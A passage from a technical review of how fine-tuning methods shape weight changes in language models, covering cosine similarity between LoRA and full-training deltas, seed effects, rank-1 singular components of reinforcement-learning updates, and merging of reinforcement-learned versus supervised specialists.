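*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing control. It keeps the subject fixed and varies the training method. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four answers to each of about 40,000 math problems, and a program marked them right or wrong. Nikolich and colleagues used these answers to train rank-32 adapters for the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with six "offline" methods, which learn from a fixed set of answers. They also used two "online" methods, in which the model sampled new answers to math problems as it learned.

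| Method | How it uses the answers | Cosine with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Imitates only the correct ones | 0.98 |
| RIFT | Imitates them with weights set by the reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | Weights each one by its advantage in its group | about 0.74 |
| DFT | Weights each token by the model's own probability for it | 0.57 |
| DPO | Compares a better answer with a worse one | about 0.06 |
| Online GRPO | Samples new answers and uses group advantages | 0.025 |
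| Online DAPO | A variant of online GRPO without the drift penalty | about 0.02 |

The weight changes from SFT, RFT and RIFT had pairwise cosines of at least 0.94. In their summary for the ICML conference, Nikolich and colleagues call most offline reinforcement learning "SFT in disguise". The weight changes from the two online methods had cosines close to zero with those from SFT, and −0.16 with each other.

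Among runs that all trained on math, cosines ranged from 0.98 to −0.16. A low cosine can therefore arise without a change of domain, so a cosine of −0.16 between a math run and a code run would not be enough to show that the difference in domain caused it.

The cosine of −0.16 means the two deltas were slightly opposed, since the chance level would be only about 0.0003 even if both runs began with the same random A matrices. The notes that accompany the adapters describe −0.16 as roughly perpendicular because the online deltas are about ten times shorter than the SFT delta, but cosine similarity ignores length. It is unexplained why two closely related algorithms would produce opposed weight changes on math problems.

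Nikolich and colleagues attribute the gap between offline and online training to sampling. That is plausible, since the offline runs all imitated the same text by another model while the online runs learned from their own answers. But the runs also differed in length and learning rate. The online GRPO run took 600 steps, while the offline comparison used step 1,000. The paper gives the online learning rate as 0.000001 in one place and 0.00001 in another, compared with 0.000005 for SFT. When they changed the learning rate tenfold in otherwise identical SFT runs, the cosine between the deltas was only about 0.55.

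Another reason for caution is that the online deltas may contain little improvement in math to compare. The starting checkpoint already solved 94.0% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Online GRPO left the score at 93.7% and online DAPO at 93.3%. SFT lowered it to 87.6%, so the SFT delta contains something harmful. On the 30 problems of AIME'26, online GRPO solved one more than the starting checkpoint and online DAPO solved the same number. The two online deltas might have been more alike if both runs had made large gains.

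### Two seeds, one dataset

Nikolich and colleagues also repeated SFT on the same data with a second seed. The deltas from the two runs had a cosine of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at a rate a hundred times higher. With the same seed, the SFT and RFT deltas had a cosine of 0.996, so changing the seed altered the direction far more than changing the training method.

The random A matrix in each adapter caused the small cosine. In the leading component of the deltas, the two seeds' output directions had a cosine of 0.99, but their input directions had a cosine of only 0.07. Multiplying these gives 0.07, the cosine of the whole deltas. Averaging the two deltas raised the loss by only 0.004, and Nikolich and colleagues conclude that the seeds had found the same solution. The averaging test is fairly easy to pass when both deltas are short, but the agreement between output directions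 is hard to explain otherwise.

Other work on ordinary fine-tuning points to the same cause. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) compared adapters for a classification task and a summarization task. When both started from the same random initialization, their A matrices ended up highly similar because of it. The initialization affected the B matrices less. *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained two copies of a model to classify sentiment and two to match questions with answers. The B matrices were much more similar within a task than between tasks, while the A matrices had no consistent relationship with the task.

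We can estimate how strong the effect is. Let G be the change that full training would make to a matrix in its first update. B starts at zero, so the first update can't change A yet. With plain gradient descent the adapter's delta after that update is proportional to

G AᵀA

which is approximately the part of G that lies along A's r random input directions. The matrix has n input directions in all. An adapter therefore captures on average r/n of the squared length of G, and two adapters with independent A matrices capture different parts of it. The cosine between those parts also averages r/n. For rank 16 and 4,096 inputs, this is about 0.004. Two runs that were trying to make exactly the same change would begin with a cosine of 0.004, which looks almost perpendicular.

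As training continues, A moves too. If the same input directions are useful in both runs, their A matrices turn towards those directions and the cosine rises. In the adapters that Nikolich and colleagues trained, r/n is about 0.01. The cosine was 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, where A could move furthest.

McClendon doesn't report whether his specialists shared their initial A matrices, and the answer changes what his cosine means:

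| | Same initial A | Independent initial A |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine expected by chance | about 0.0002 | about 0.00001 to 0.00002 |
| Cosine if both runs make the same change | close to 1 | about 0.004 at first, rising as A moves |

If the two specialists share the same A, the comparison depends mainly on the 22 million numbers in the B matrices, and the cosine expected by chance is still hundreds of times smaller than 0.06. Their weight changes are therefore more similar than chance would predict, whether or not they share A.

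How much the specialists share depends on whether their adapters started from the same A matrix. If they did, a cosine of 0.06 suggests that the shared part makes up about 6% of the squared length. If the A matrices were independent, the specialists could have learned nearly the same thing and still have that cosine. Two adapters that start from independent A matrices and learn the same change should begin with a cosine near 0.004 and rise from there. McClendon's figures fit that pattern, since his cosine rose steadily from 0.002. He argues that an artifact of the adapters would have kept it at the floor, but that is true of random adapters, not of adapters that learn the same change. His final 0.10 is slightly above the 0.07 that Nikolich and colleagues measured between two seeds on identical data. The two experiments differ in rank, method and learning rate, so the comparison isn't conclusive,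 but it makes 0.10 hard to read as evidence of mostly separate changes.

This problem affects only adapters. Wang and colleagues trained their five Qwen specialists without LoRA, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues also trained without it in their main merging experiments, so those deltas contain no random A. Full training still varies from run to run for other reasons, such as the order of the questions and the answers the model samples.

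### Correcting for the seed

Suppose that a run on domain 1 produces the delta s + a + e. As before, s is the change that both domains share and a is the change specific to domain 1. The new term e is an accident of that one run, which another seed would replace with something unrelated. If all the parts are perpendicular and every delta has length L, then

cosine between two runs on domain 1 = (‖s‖² + ‖a‖²) / L²

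cosine between runs on domains 1 and 2 = ‖s‖² / L²

Dividing the second by the first removes L, and with it the accidents:

shared fraction of the repeatable change = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖a‖²)

This is the number that the debate about shared and separate abilities needs, and a cosine between domains can't provide it alone. For a cosine between domains of 0.06, the result depends entirely on the control:

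| Cosine between two runs on the same domain | Shared fraction |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.5% |
| 0.12 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 100% |

If the two domains have different same-domain cosines, the divisor is the square root of their product. The same-domain and cross-domain pairs must either all share an initial A or all use independent ones. The runs should also have equal training lengths and learning rates, since both affect the cosine. The correction is unreliable when the same-domain cosine is close to chance, because it then divides one very small number by another.

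Few controls of this kind have been published. Mukherjee and colleagues compared different seeds but measured only support overlap, and the math models that Wu and colleagues compared differed in more than the seed.

An older experiment comes closer. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) ran reinforcement learning several times from one fine-tuned checkpoint, with the same prompts and the same reward model, which scored answers by human preference. The deltas were nearly perpendicular (about 90°). Those runs updated the model's weights directly, so a random A can't be the reason. Merging them gave a model with a higher reward than the separate runs, so perpendicular deltas can merge cleanly without any difference in domain. But "about 90°" is too coarse for the correction above, since a cosine of 0.10 is an angle of 84°. The reward in these runs was also not for checkable reasoning.

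The files needed for a better measurement are already public. In *Capability Vectors*, AlexWortega released the 28 adapters that accompany the work of Nikolich and colleagues. They include online GRPO and online DAPO runs, each at three learning rates with two seeds per rate. These form six pairs of reinforcement-learning runs on the same math problems, with the runs in each pair differing only in seed. The identity that McClendon used would give their cosines with very little computation. The release notes report the seed comparison for SFT but not for these pairs. Because the two seeds also start from different A matrices, the pairs would show how low a cosine can fall when neither the domain nor the method changes. They wouldn't provide a matching comparison with another domain, because every adapter in the collection was trained on math.

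## How much of a reinforcement-learning update lies in its largest singular direction

If a small part of each delta produces most of the gain, comparing those parts would show what two runs have in common better than the cosine between the whole deltas. Cai and colleagues propose that this part is the rank-1 component of each matrix's delta, because it keeps most of the gain when scaled to the full delta's length.

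### Testing the rank-1 component alone

The test has four steps:

1. Subtract the starting weights from the trained ones and split each matrix's delta ΔW by singular value decomposition.
2. Keep the largest piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and discard the others.
3. Multiply it by α = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ‖, which makes it as long as the full delta.
4. Add the result to the starting weights and measure the model's accuracy.

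Cai and colleagues call the norm in step 3 the L2 norm, but they must mean the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the delta's squared entries. The L2 norm of a matrix often means its largest singular value, in which case both norms would equal σ₁ and α would always be 1. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) use the same test in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* and name the Frobenius norm. The two papers share a corresponding author, so the second isn't an independent replication.

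The models had between 7 and 32 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families. The reinforcement-learning algorithms included PPO, RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. The abstract lists eight models and seven algorithms, but the introduction lists thirteen models and ten algorithms. Almost all the training was on math, and five of the six benchmarks were math tests. The sixth, GPQA, has science questions.

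On average, the rank-1 models had 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of the gains, but this relative accuracy also counts what the starting model could already do. If training raises a score from 60 to 80, the starting model has a relative accuracy of 75%, and a relative accuracy of 99.17% means a score of 79.3, or about 97% of the gain. The two measures differ less on hard tests, where the starting model has a smaller share of the final accuracy. After 5% of its training, Qwen3-8B-Base had reached 77% of its final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but only 26% on AIME'24.

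Other training methods gave very different results:

| Training method | Average length of the delta | Rank-1 share of the length | Accuracy kept, rank-1 only | Accuracy kept, top 90% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.25% | 93.25% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% | 89.25% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 46.75% |
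| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23.25% |

Accuracy here is measured on MATH-500, relative to the fully trained model's accuracy. DAPO scores exactly 100% at all eight ranks tested, so the figures are probably capped.

The rank-1 SFT change must have broken the model, not just lost the gain from training, because the starting checkpoint, Qwen3-8B-Base, can solve well over half of such problems without further training. Rescaling may be partly responsible. It multiplies the SFT component by about 13 and the DAPO component by about 5, and the resulting SFT change is about a thousand times longer than the DAPO one. In the table, the rank-1 component keeps steadily less accuracy as the deltas get longer. Accuracy doesn't follow the rank-1 share, since distillation on the teacher's answers has the second-highest share but the lowest accuracy. A model may simply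 tolerate a very short change along one direction better than a very long one.

Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, though. The smallest 10% of singular values hold at most a tenth of the squared length, so removing them requires scaling up the rest by no more than about 5%. Yet the SFT model lost more than half its accuracy without them, so its performance apparently depends on many directions, including weak ones.

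Cai and colleagues also varied the strength of the rank-1 component. As strength increased, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, peaking when the component was about 0.7 times the full delta's length. For DAPO, the component's original length is about 0.19 times the full delta's, so the peak is at more than three times its original strength. Ye and colleagues state that the component is too small to have an effect without rescaling.

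The experiment amplifies the leading direction beyond its strength in the fully trained model. If the direction is too weak at its original strength to produce the gain, much of the trained model's improvement must come from the other directions, or from their combination with the first. The experiment shows that one amplified direction can replace the whole weight change, but not that this direction produces most of the improvement in the trained model.

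Cai and colleagues also tested other singular directions one at a time. Several with large singular values improved reasoning substantially, though less than the first direction did. Singular directions are perpendicular by construction, so perpendicular changes within a single math run can produce similar gains. Perpendicular changes from a math run and a code run could also produce similar gains.

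### Share of the length and share of the gain

A direction can produce most of the gain without holding most of the delta's squared length, and in full reinforcement learning it holds very little. The published figures are easy to misread because papers define the leading direction's share differently. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, divide σ₁ by the sum of all the singular values and call the result the energy ratio. Cai and colleagues divide the component's length by the delta's length. The cosine formulas need the square of that second ratio. Two examples show how far apart these measures can be:

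| Singular values | σ₁ / sum of all | Share of length | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 67% | 89% | 80% |
| 10, followed by 4,095 values of 1 | 0.24% | 15% | 2.4% |

The 19.3% for DAPO is a share of length, so the rank-1 component holds only about 3.7% of the squared length. For SFT the figure is about 0.6%. Both are higher than the roughly 0.1% held by the largest rank-1 component of a 4,096 by 4,096 random matrix. Ye and colleagues found the same general shape in the models they examined: one large singular value, a rapid drop, and then a long, nearly linear decline that accounts for almost all the squared length.

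Chen and colleagues found that their ratio rose early in training and was higher with LoRA than with full training. Some of that difference comes from LoRA's limited rank. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so its ratio can't be below 6.25%, while the minimum for a full 4,096-wide matrix is 0.02%.

The cosine between two whole deltas can be close to zero even when their rank-1 components match, because those components hold so little of the squared length. If a math run and a code run shared only their rank-1 components, each with 3.7% of the squared length, the cosine would be 0.037, although either component might reproduce most of the gain after rescaling.

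But 0.037 is thousands of times larger than the cosine of 0.00001 that Zhu, Jin and colleagues reported for their four specialists. If their rank-1 components had a similar share of the squared length, those components can't have been nearly identical across domains, unless the rest of the deltas happened to offset their contribution to the cosine. The components could still have shared an output direction, because the cosine would also be close to zero if their input directions were unrelated.

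### A different meaning of rank-1

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, also report that a rank-1 approximation preserves nearly all the gain from reinforcement learning, without rescaling. However, they apply singular value decomposition to a different matrix. They flatten each checkpoint's delta for a given weight matrix into a row and stack the rows from successive checkpoints. The leading direction of this stack is the main line along which the weight matrix moved during training.

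A matrix can move along a straight line without its delta having low rank. If every training step adds the same random matrix D, the delta after t steps is tD. All the checkpoints lie on one line, so the stack of their deltas has rank 1, but D can have thousands of equally important singular directions. The experiments by Wei and colleagues therefore test whether training follows a straight line and don't confirm the claim about each matrix's largest singular direction.

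Some straightness is automatic because each checkpoint's delta contains all the earlier changes. For a random walk in a very high-dimensional space, about 81% of the checkpoints' total squared length lies along one direction, and a straight line fits the walk's progress in that direction with an R² of about 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. Wei and colleagues report only slightly higher values, above 0.98 for most matrices. The preserved accuracy is better evidence that the main direction matters.

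Their comparison includes an outside test of AlphaRL, the method that Cai and colleagues built on the matrix version of rank-1. AlphaRL uses the rank-1 components of early checkpoints to predict those of the finished model. Given the first 15% to 20% of training, it achieved these scores on the MATH test:

| Model | Start | Full training | AlphaRL | Extending the whole delta in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
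| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 80.7 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 85.0 | 87.2 |

AlphaRL recovered 76% to 82% of the gain, and extending the whole weight change did better on all three models. The shortfall may come from errors in AlphaRL's prediction rather than from discarding the other singular directions, so this doesn't refute the original truncation result.

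### What the leading direction changes in the answers

Cai and colleagues gave the starting model the first 20 tokens of a rank-1 model's answers and had it complete them. This brought its accuracy close to that of the fully trained model. The tokens that reinforcement learning had changed were often opening words such as "Alright" or words such as "Wait" that introduce a correction. The leading direction may therefore mainly switch the starting model into a way of working that it already had available. This could plausibly help with code and logic as well as math.

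One experiment without math training is consistent with this. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play games against itself, including Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. The finished model won 65% of its poker games against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, and its rank-1 version won 62%. During training, the model's MATH-500 score also rose, from 45% at an early checkpoint to 77%. The rank-1 version scored 77% too, so the leading direction learned from games was enough to produce a large gain in math.

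The gain probably overstates how much reasoning improved. Wei and colleagues measured 64.0% on the MATH test for the same base model before any reinforcement learning, well above the 45% from the early poker checkpoint. Differences in prompts or answer formats can evidently change this model's score a lot, so some of the gain may again have come from finishing answers properly.

### What the other directions contribute

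Ye and colleagues tested whether training needs the other directions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Every ten steps they replaced the accumulated delta with its rank-1 component and resumed training. Rewards on the training questions stayed well below those of ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on held-out questions was only slightly lower. They call this "implicit reward overfitting", meaning that the other directions mostly help with the training questions. They tested only two models, on fairly simple tasks. Training also updated every direction between replacements, so the other directions were never completely absent.

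Outside math, discarding them had a clearer cost. Ye and colleagues extracted the rank-1 component once, after training, and tested instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and multiple-choice questions about safety (SafetyBench). For one 7B model the scores were:

| Model | IFEval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.7 | 74.6 | 45.0 | 78.3 |
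| Qwen2.5-7B-R1, after reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 74.3 | 52.9 | 77.4 |
| Rank-1 version | 74.6 | 71.2 | 49.6 | 73.2 |

Across the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, 15 of the 16 scores fell, and the average change was −3.5 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded directions preserve the model's general abilities.

The first row of the table shows that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting checkpoint, scored higher than the full reinforcement-learned model on IFEval, MMLU and SafetyBench. Removing part of what reinforcement learning had added should, on its own, have moved the model back towards that checkpoint. Instead, the rank-1 version did worse than both. Either the discarded directions had been offsetting harm done by the leading one, or amplifying the leading direction caused the harm. Testing the rank-1 component at several strengths on these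 benchmarks would help to show which explanation is right.

On MMLU-Pro, where reinforcement learning did help, the rank-1 version kept about 58% of the gain, far less than the near-complete recovery reported for math. This suggests that the leading direction captures less of the gain outside the training domain. Similarly, when Zhu, Jin and colleagues merged rank-1 components, the merged model kept most of the math gain but very little of the code gain.

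A fifth model, Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1, behaved differently. Its rank-1 version scored 66.1 on SafetyBench, compared with 45.2 for the full model. The model's training had also included two stages of SFT, so truncation probably removed some of the damage from SFT along with the effects of reinforcement learning.

### Output directions and input directions

Ye and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter with GRPO and compared it with the rank-1 component of a fully trained model. The two had consistently more similar output directions (left singular vectors) than input directions (right singular vectors), but overall similarity was near zero. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes how the model selects its outputs, and that the inputs to each layer vary too much with context to produce one stable direction.

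The near-zero similarity may come from the formula. As printed, it takes the Frobenius norm of the entry-by-entry product of the two matrices instead of summing the product's entries. For two identical 4,096 by 4,096 rank-1 matrices with random directions, this would give about 0.0007, while cosine similarity would give 1. This problem doesn't affect the angles between the separate directions.

LoRA's usual initialization could explain the difference between the two sides more simply. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the output side learns first while the input side is still mostly random. The SFT adapters that Nikolich and colleagues trained with different seeds had the same pattern.

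Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, tested both the initialization with B at zero and the reverse, with A at zero. The output directions generally turned more during training when B started at zero, and the input directions turned more when A did. This makes it likely that the adapter's starting values explain at least part of the asymmetry, although they measured movement within a run, not agreement with a fully trained model. Two fully trained models would give a cleaner comparison.

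### Concentration and rotation during training

Liu and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on GSM8K and MATH with eight models and four learning rates. They summarized how evenly a delta spreads over its singular directions with the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

The effective rank ranges from 1, when the whole update lies in one direction, to r, when all r directions are equally strong. For example, singular values of 4 and 2 account for 0.8 and 0.2 of the sum of squared singular values, which gives an effective rank of about 1.65.

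The effective rank fell during GRPO training at every learning rate. With SFT, it began to rise after about 25 steps at the middle learning rates, which also gave the best results for models that benefited from SFT. So reinforcement learning concentrates the weight change in fewer directions, at least in small adapters trained on math.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues changed SFT into GRPO one step at a time. Training on the model's own correct answers still behaved like SFT. When they kept the same stored answers but subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's weight, training behaved like GRPO. Sampling new answers and adding GRPO's other features made no qualitative difference. The subtraction gives a negative weight to wrong answers, which previously had no weight, so the contrast between right and wrong answers may concentrate the delta. The same subtraction cancels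 shared score functions in the theorem of Zhu, Jin and colleagues.

The directions in which the update is concentrated also kept changing during training. At small learning rates, GRPO adapters moved away from their early singular directions faster than SFT adapters did. This makes the directions hard to predict. Cai and colleagues reported that the rank-1 component evolves almost linearly, with an average R² of 0.914. But Chen and colleagues fitted straight lines to the first ten checkpoints of several runs, used them to predict the next five, and found that R² was negative for more than half of the updates, meaning the predictions were worse than simply using the average. A comparison between domains should therefore use checkpoints from similar points in training, preferably several.

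### How the base model affects where changes occur

The leading singular directions of a delta are different from those of the starting weights W₀. Zhu and colleagues call the leading directions of W₀ its principal directions and argue that reinforcement learning avoids them. RLVR left the principal directions and singular values of W₀ almost unchanged, while SFT changed both much more.

Small updates would produce much of this difference anyway. The paper uses a standard bound from matrix theory:

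sin(angle of rotation) ≤ (largest singular value of ΔW) / (gap between the kth and next singular values of W₀)

The angle measures how far the top k singular directions rotate during training. A very small delta can't rotate them far, whatever its direction, and reinforcement-learning deltas are typically much smaller than SFT deltas.

Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt W₀ from its leading singular components and called the largest entries in the result "principal weights". RLVR changed fewer of these, and more of the smallest weights, than expected by chance. Rounding could cause both effects, because it hides small changes to large weights, and principal weights tend to be large. Comparing principal weights with other weights of equal size would be more convincing.

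Their training experiments are better evidence. A run that could change only the principal half of the weights learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. A run limited to small or non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, closely matched ordinary training. Rounding may have put the principal weights at a disadvantage here too. PiSSA, a form of LoRA that starts its adapters along the principal directions, had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA in their tests and often collapsed at high learning rates.

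In five models trained from one 1.5B checkpoint on different data, the changes formed stripes in the same places, along rows in three of the attention matrices and along columns in the fourth. Each row of a matrix produces one of its outputs, so if a math run and a code run concentrate their changes in the same rows, their leading output directions will be concentrated there too, even if the runs have learned nothing in common. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, two random output directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, which rises to 0.05 if both are limited to the same 400 rows.

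The base model could align the input directions more strongly. Ye and colleagues write the gradient for a matrix as an average of terms A δ xᵀ, where A is an answer's advantage, x is the matrix's input at one token, and δ describes how the token's probability depends on the matrix's output. If all inputs contain the same large component m, the gradient contains the piece (average of A δ) mᵀ, whether the text is math or code. Both runs could then have m as their leading input direction simply because the base model produces it for all kinds of text.

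Ye and colleagues use the same expression to argue that the leading direction dominates because each term is a rank-1 matrix. But SFT gradients also consist of such terms, and an average of many different rank-1 matrices can have a high rank. The expression better explains how a base model could influence the directions than why one is enough in reinforcement learning.

Similar caution applies to the fall in overlap after Zhu and colleagues rotated some starting weights, because rotating a matrix also moves its delta to different positions. Two runs could learn the same change and still overlap little in position if one trained in rotated coordinates. Undoing the known rotation before comparing the singular directions would show whether the underlying change was also different.

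### A test of leading directions across domains

None of these studies compares the leading directions of math, code and logic runs from one checkpoint. The comparison needs at least two runs per domain that differ only in their random seeds, with equal training lengths and learning rates. Full training is preferable because it avoids the random starting matrices in LoRA. The test could then proceed as follows:

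1. Take the top k output directions of each matrix's delta as the columns of U, and the top k input directions as the columns of V.
2. For two runs, compute U₁ᵀU₂. Its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles, which measure how closely two sets of directions can be matched. Do the same for V.
3. Average the squared cosines. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about k/m for unrelated directions in m dimensions, or 0.004 for k = 16 and m = 4,096.
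4. Compare the values for pairs of seeds within a domain, for pairs of domains, and for a control run that rewards only the answer format.

The choice of k matters because singular directions are unstable when neighbouring singular values are nearly equal. Ye and colleagues observed a large first singular value, which suggests that k = 1 is reasonable for many matrices, but using a range of k would be safer.

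The format-only run is needed to estimate how much similarity comes from the base model and from learning to finish an answer properly. An instruction-following run would be a poor substitute, since the one trained by Wang and colleagues also improved considerably at math. With made-up values for the average squared cosine, the main outcomes would be:

| Two math runs | Math and code | Math and format only | Likely interpretation |
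|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | Math and code share a change beyond format |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | The similarity comes from the base model or the format |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | The leading changes are mostly separate |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Runs vary too much for the test to decide |

Principal angles ignore signs and how the directions are paired. If two runs use the same input and output directions but push the outputs in opposite ways, the angles are still zero. For k = 1, the signed product (u₁ · u₂)(v₁ · v₂), where the subscripts now refer to the two runs, is 1 for identical changes and −1 for opposite ones.

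Even a clear match would need a behavioural check. One could add the math run's rank-1 component to the starting checkpoint and test the resulting model on code, then remove the same direction from the code run's delta and measure how much of the code gain is lost. Repeating both tests with the format-only run's leading direction would show whether the math direction contributes anything beyond what the format direction does.

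A rough first version requires no training. The five public models that Zhu and colleagues compared include DeepScaleR, trained on math, and DeepCoder and Archer-Code, both trained on code, all from the same 1.5B checkpoint. The set has no logic model, and the two code models are an imperfect control because they differ in data and recipe as well as seed. Still, if the code models' leading directions were no closer to each other than to the math model's, training on code would probably not have a distinctive leading direction that this method could detect.

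## Merging reinforcement-learned specialists and merging supervised ones

Reinforcement-learning specialists often merge well, either because their domains are compatible or because the training method makes deltas easy to merge. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (ICLR 2026), Ren, Lu and colleagues trained specialists from Llama-3.1-8B in math, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and document ranking, once with SFT and once with GRPO. They then merged pairs of specialists trained with the same method, using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. DARE sets a random share of each delta's entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate, and they combined the resulting deltas with TIES.

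Each merged score below is an average over the four pairs that include that domain's specialist. The last column shows how far the average of the five scores fell.

| Model | Math | Code | Instructions | Puzzles | Ranking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT specialists | 61.9 | 60.5 | 63.9 | 86.2 | 52.8 | none |
| SFT, plain average | 52.0 | 56.0 | 49.2 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 26% |
| SFT, TIES | 56.8 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 51.3 | 23% |
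| RL specialists | 64.6 | 65.6 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 55.7 | none |
| RL, plain average | 62.1 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 37.8 | 54.4 | 17% |
| RL, TIES | 63.3 | 64.3 | 90.0 | 64.6 | 53.1 | 7% |

The paper reports smaller losses for the SFT merges (22% and 19%) because it lists the SFT specialists' average as 61.5, but their five scores average 65.1. Task arithmetic and DARE gave results similar to TIES.

Ren and colleagues also used TIES to merge one to five specialists. Scores fell gradually as they added reinforcement-learning specialists and much more steeply as they added SFT specialists. They show this in a chart and give exact losses only for pairs.

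The advantage of reinforcement learning also held for two other algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE++, and for models of other sizes. On math, code and instruction following, TIES merges of SFT specialists lost 18% with a 3B model, 13% with the 8B model and 9% with a 24B model, while the reinforcement-learning merges lost 5%, 2% and 0%, respectively.

The comparison favours reinforcement learning in one respect. Before the GRPO runs, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on math, code and instruction-following examples so that it could earn useful rewards. A merged model could still use what it had learned in that stage, and those abilities count as preserved in the percentage losses. The earlier fine-tuning didn't include puzzles, and plain averaging lowered the reinforcement-learning specialists' puzzle score by 56%, not much less than the 65% drop for the SFT specialists. With TIES, the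 puzzle losses were 24% and 58%, so the earlier fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Why the reinforcement-learning deltas merged better

One of the three causes Ren and colleagues propose is that a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, which need smaller weight changes than text from another source. To isolate this effect, they used supervised training on correct answers sampled from the original model. The resulting math delta had a length of 2.36, compared with 6.50 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. The source of the answers therefore seems to affect the length a good deal, but Ren and colleagues don't report how well models trained this way merge.

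Another proposed cause is that the updates shrink as a model improves. If nearly every answer is right, most rewards are close to the average and most advantages are close to zero. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of p, the average size of the advantage is

2p(1 − p)

The average absolute advantage is 0.5 when half the answers are right, 0.18 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%, whereas SFT gives every example the same weight throughout training. The advantage shrinks less in GRPO, which divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards. Its average absolute value is then 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of answers that are right, or 0.6 at 90%. The proof also assumes that training reaches the best possible reward, and these specialists may have stopped well short of it.

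To test this explanation, Ren and colleagues tracked a "conflict norm" during training. They multiplied two deltas entry by entry, kept the negative products, which occur where the runs moved a weight in opposite directions, and took the length of the resulting vector. This norm grew much more slowly with reinforcement learning than with SFT, but it depends heavily on the lengths of the deltas. For example, the deltas (3, 1) and (−3, 1) have a conflict norm of 9. Shrinking both to a tenth of their length reduces it to 0.09 without changing the angle between them. The final reinforcement-learning deltas were about 8 to 11 times shorter than the SFT ones, which would make the conflict norm roughly 60 to 90 times smaller at identical angles.

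The rate of sign conflicts doesn't depend on length in this way, and it was also lower between the reinforcement-learning specialists than between the supervised ones, especially among the largest changes. This is some evidence about direction, but a weight that only one run changed can't be in conflict, which could also lower the rate. Unrelated deltas have opposite signs on about half the weights that both runs changed. A rate clearly below half among those weights would suggest a shared change, whereas Ren and colleagues describe the updates as perpendicular.

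The third cause is learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. Ren and colleagues trained a variant of GRPO in which every wrong answer had an advantage of zero. Its specialists averaged 68.8 on math, code and instruction following, against 73.4 for full GRPO. After the same number of training steps, they also lost more performance when merged. This is the cleanest of the three tests because it compares actual merges and changes only one part of the training. The result also fits the cancellation argument of Zhu, Jin and colleagues, because without negative advantages the components that all the score functions share no longer cancel.

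The length of the deltas could still explain much of the overall difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, since the SFT runs used a learning rate five times as high. In another experiment, Ren and colleagues moved a math specialist either towards its merge with a code specialist or the same distance in a random direction. The random move hardly affected either kind of model, while the move towards the merge harmed only the SFT model. So the harm to the SFT model depends on direction, not just distance. But the reinforcement-learned model probably moved much less, because its deltas were much shorter. Shrinking the SFT deltas to the same length before merging, or training SFT gently enough to produce deltas that short, would show how much of reinforcement learning's advantage remains.

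### RAM: full strength for changes that only one specialist made

Averaging has an obvious drawback when specialists change different weights. If only one of three specialists changed a weight, averaging cuts that change to a third, even though the other two had nothing to put in its place. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, call this "signal dilution" and propose Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM) to avoid it. RAM counts a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001, and then applies one of three rules:

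- If no specialist changed the weight, it keeps its starting value.
- If one specialist changed it, RAM adds that change in full.
- If several changed it, RAM adds the average of their changes.

A variant called RAM+ also amplifies the changes that only one specialist made. It multiplies them by

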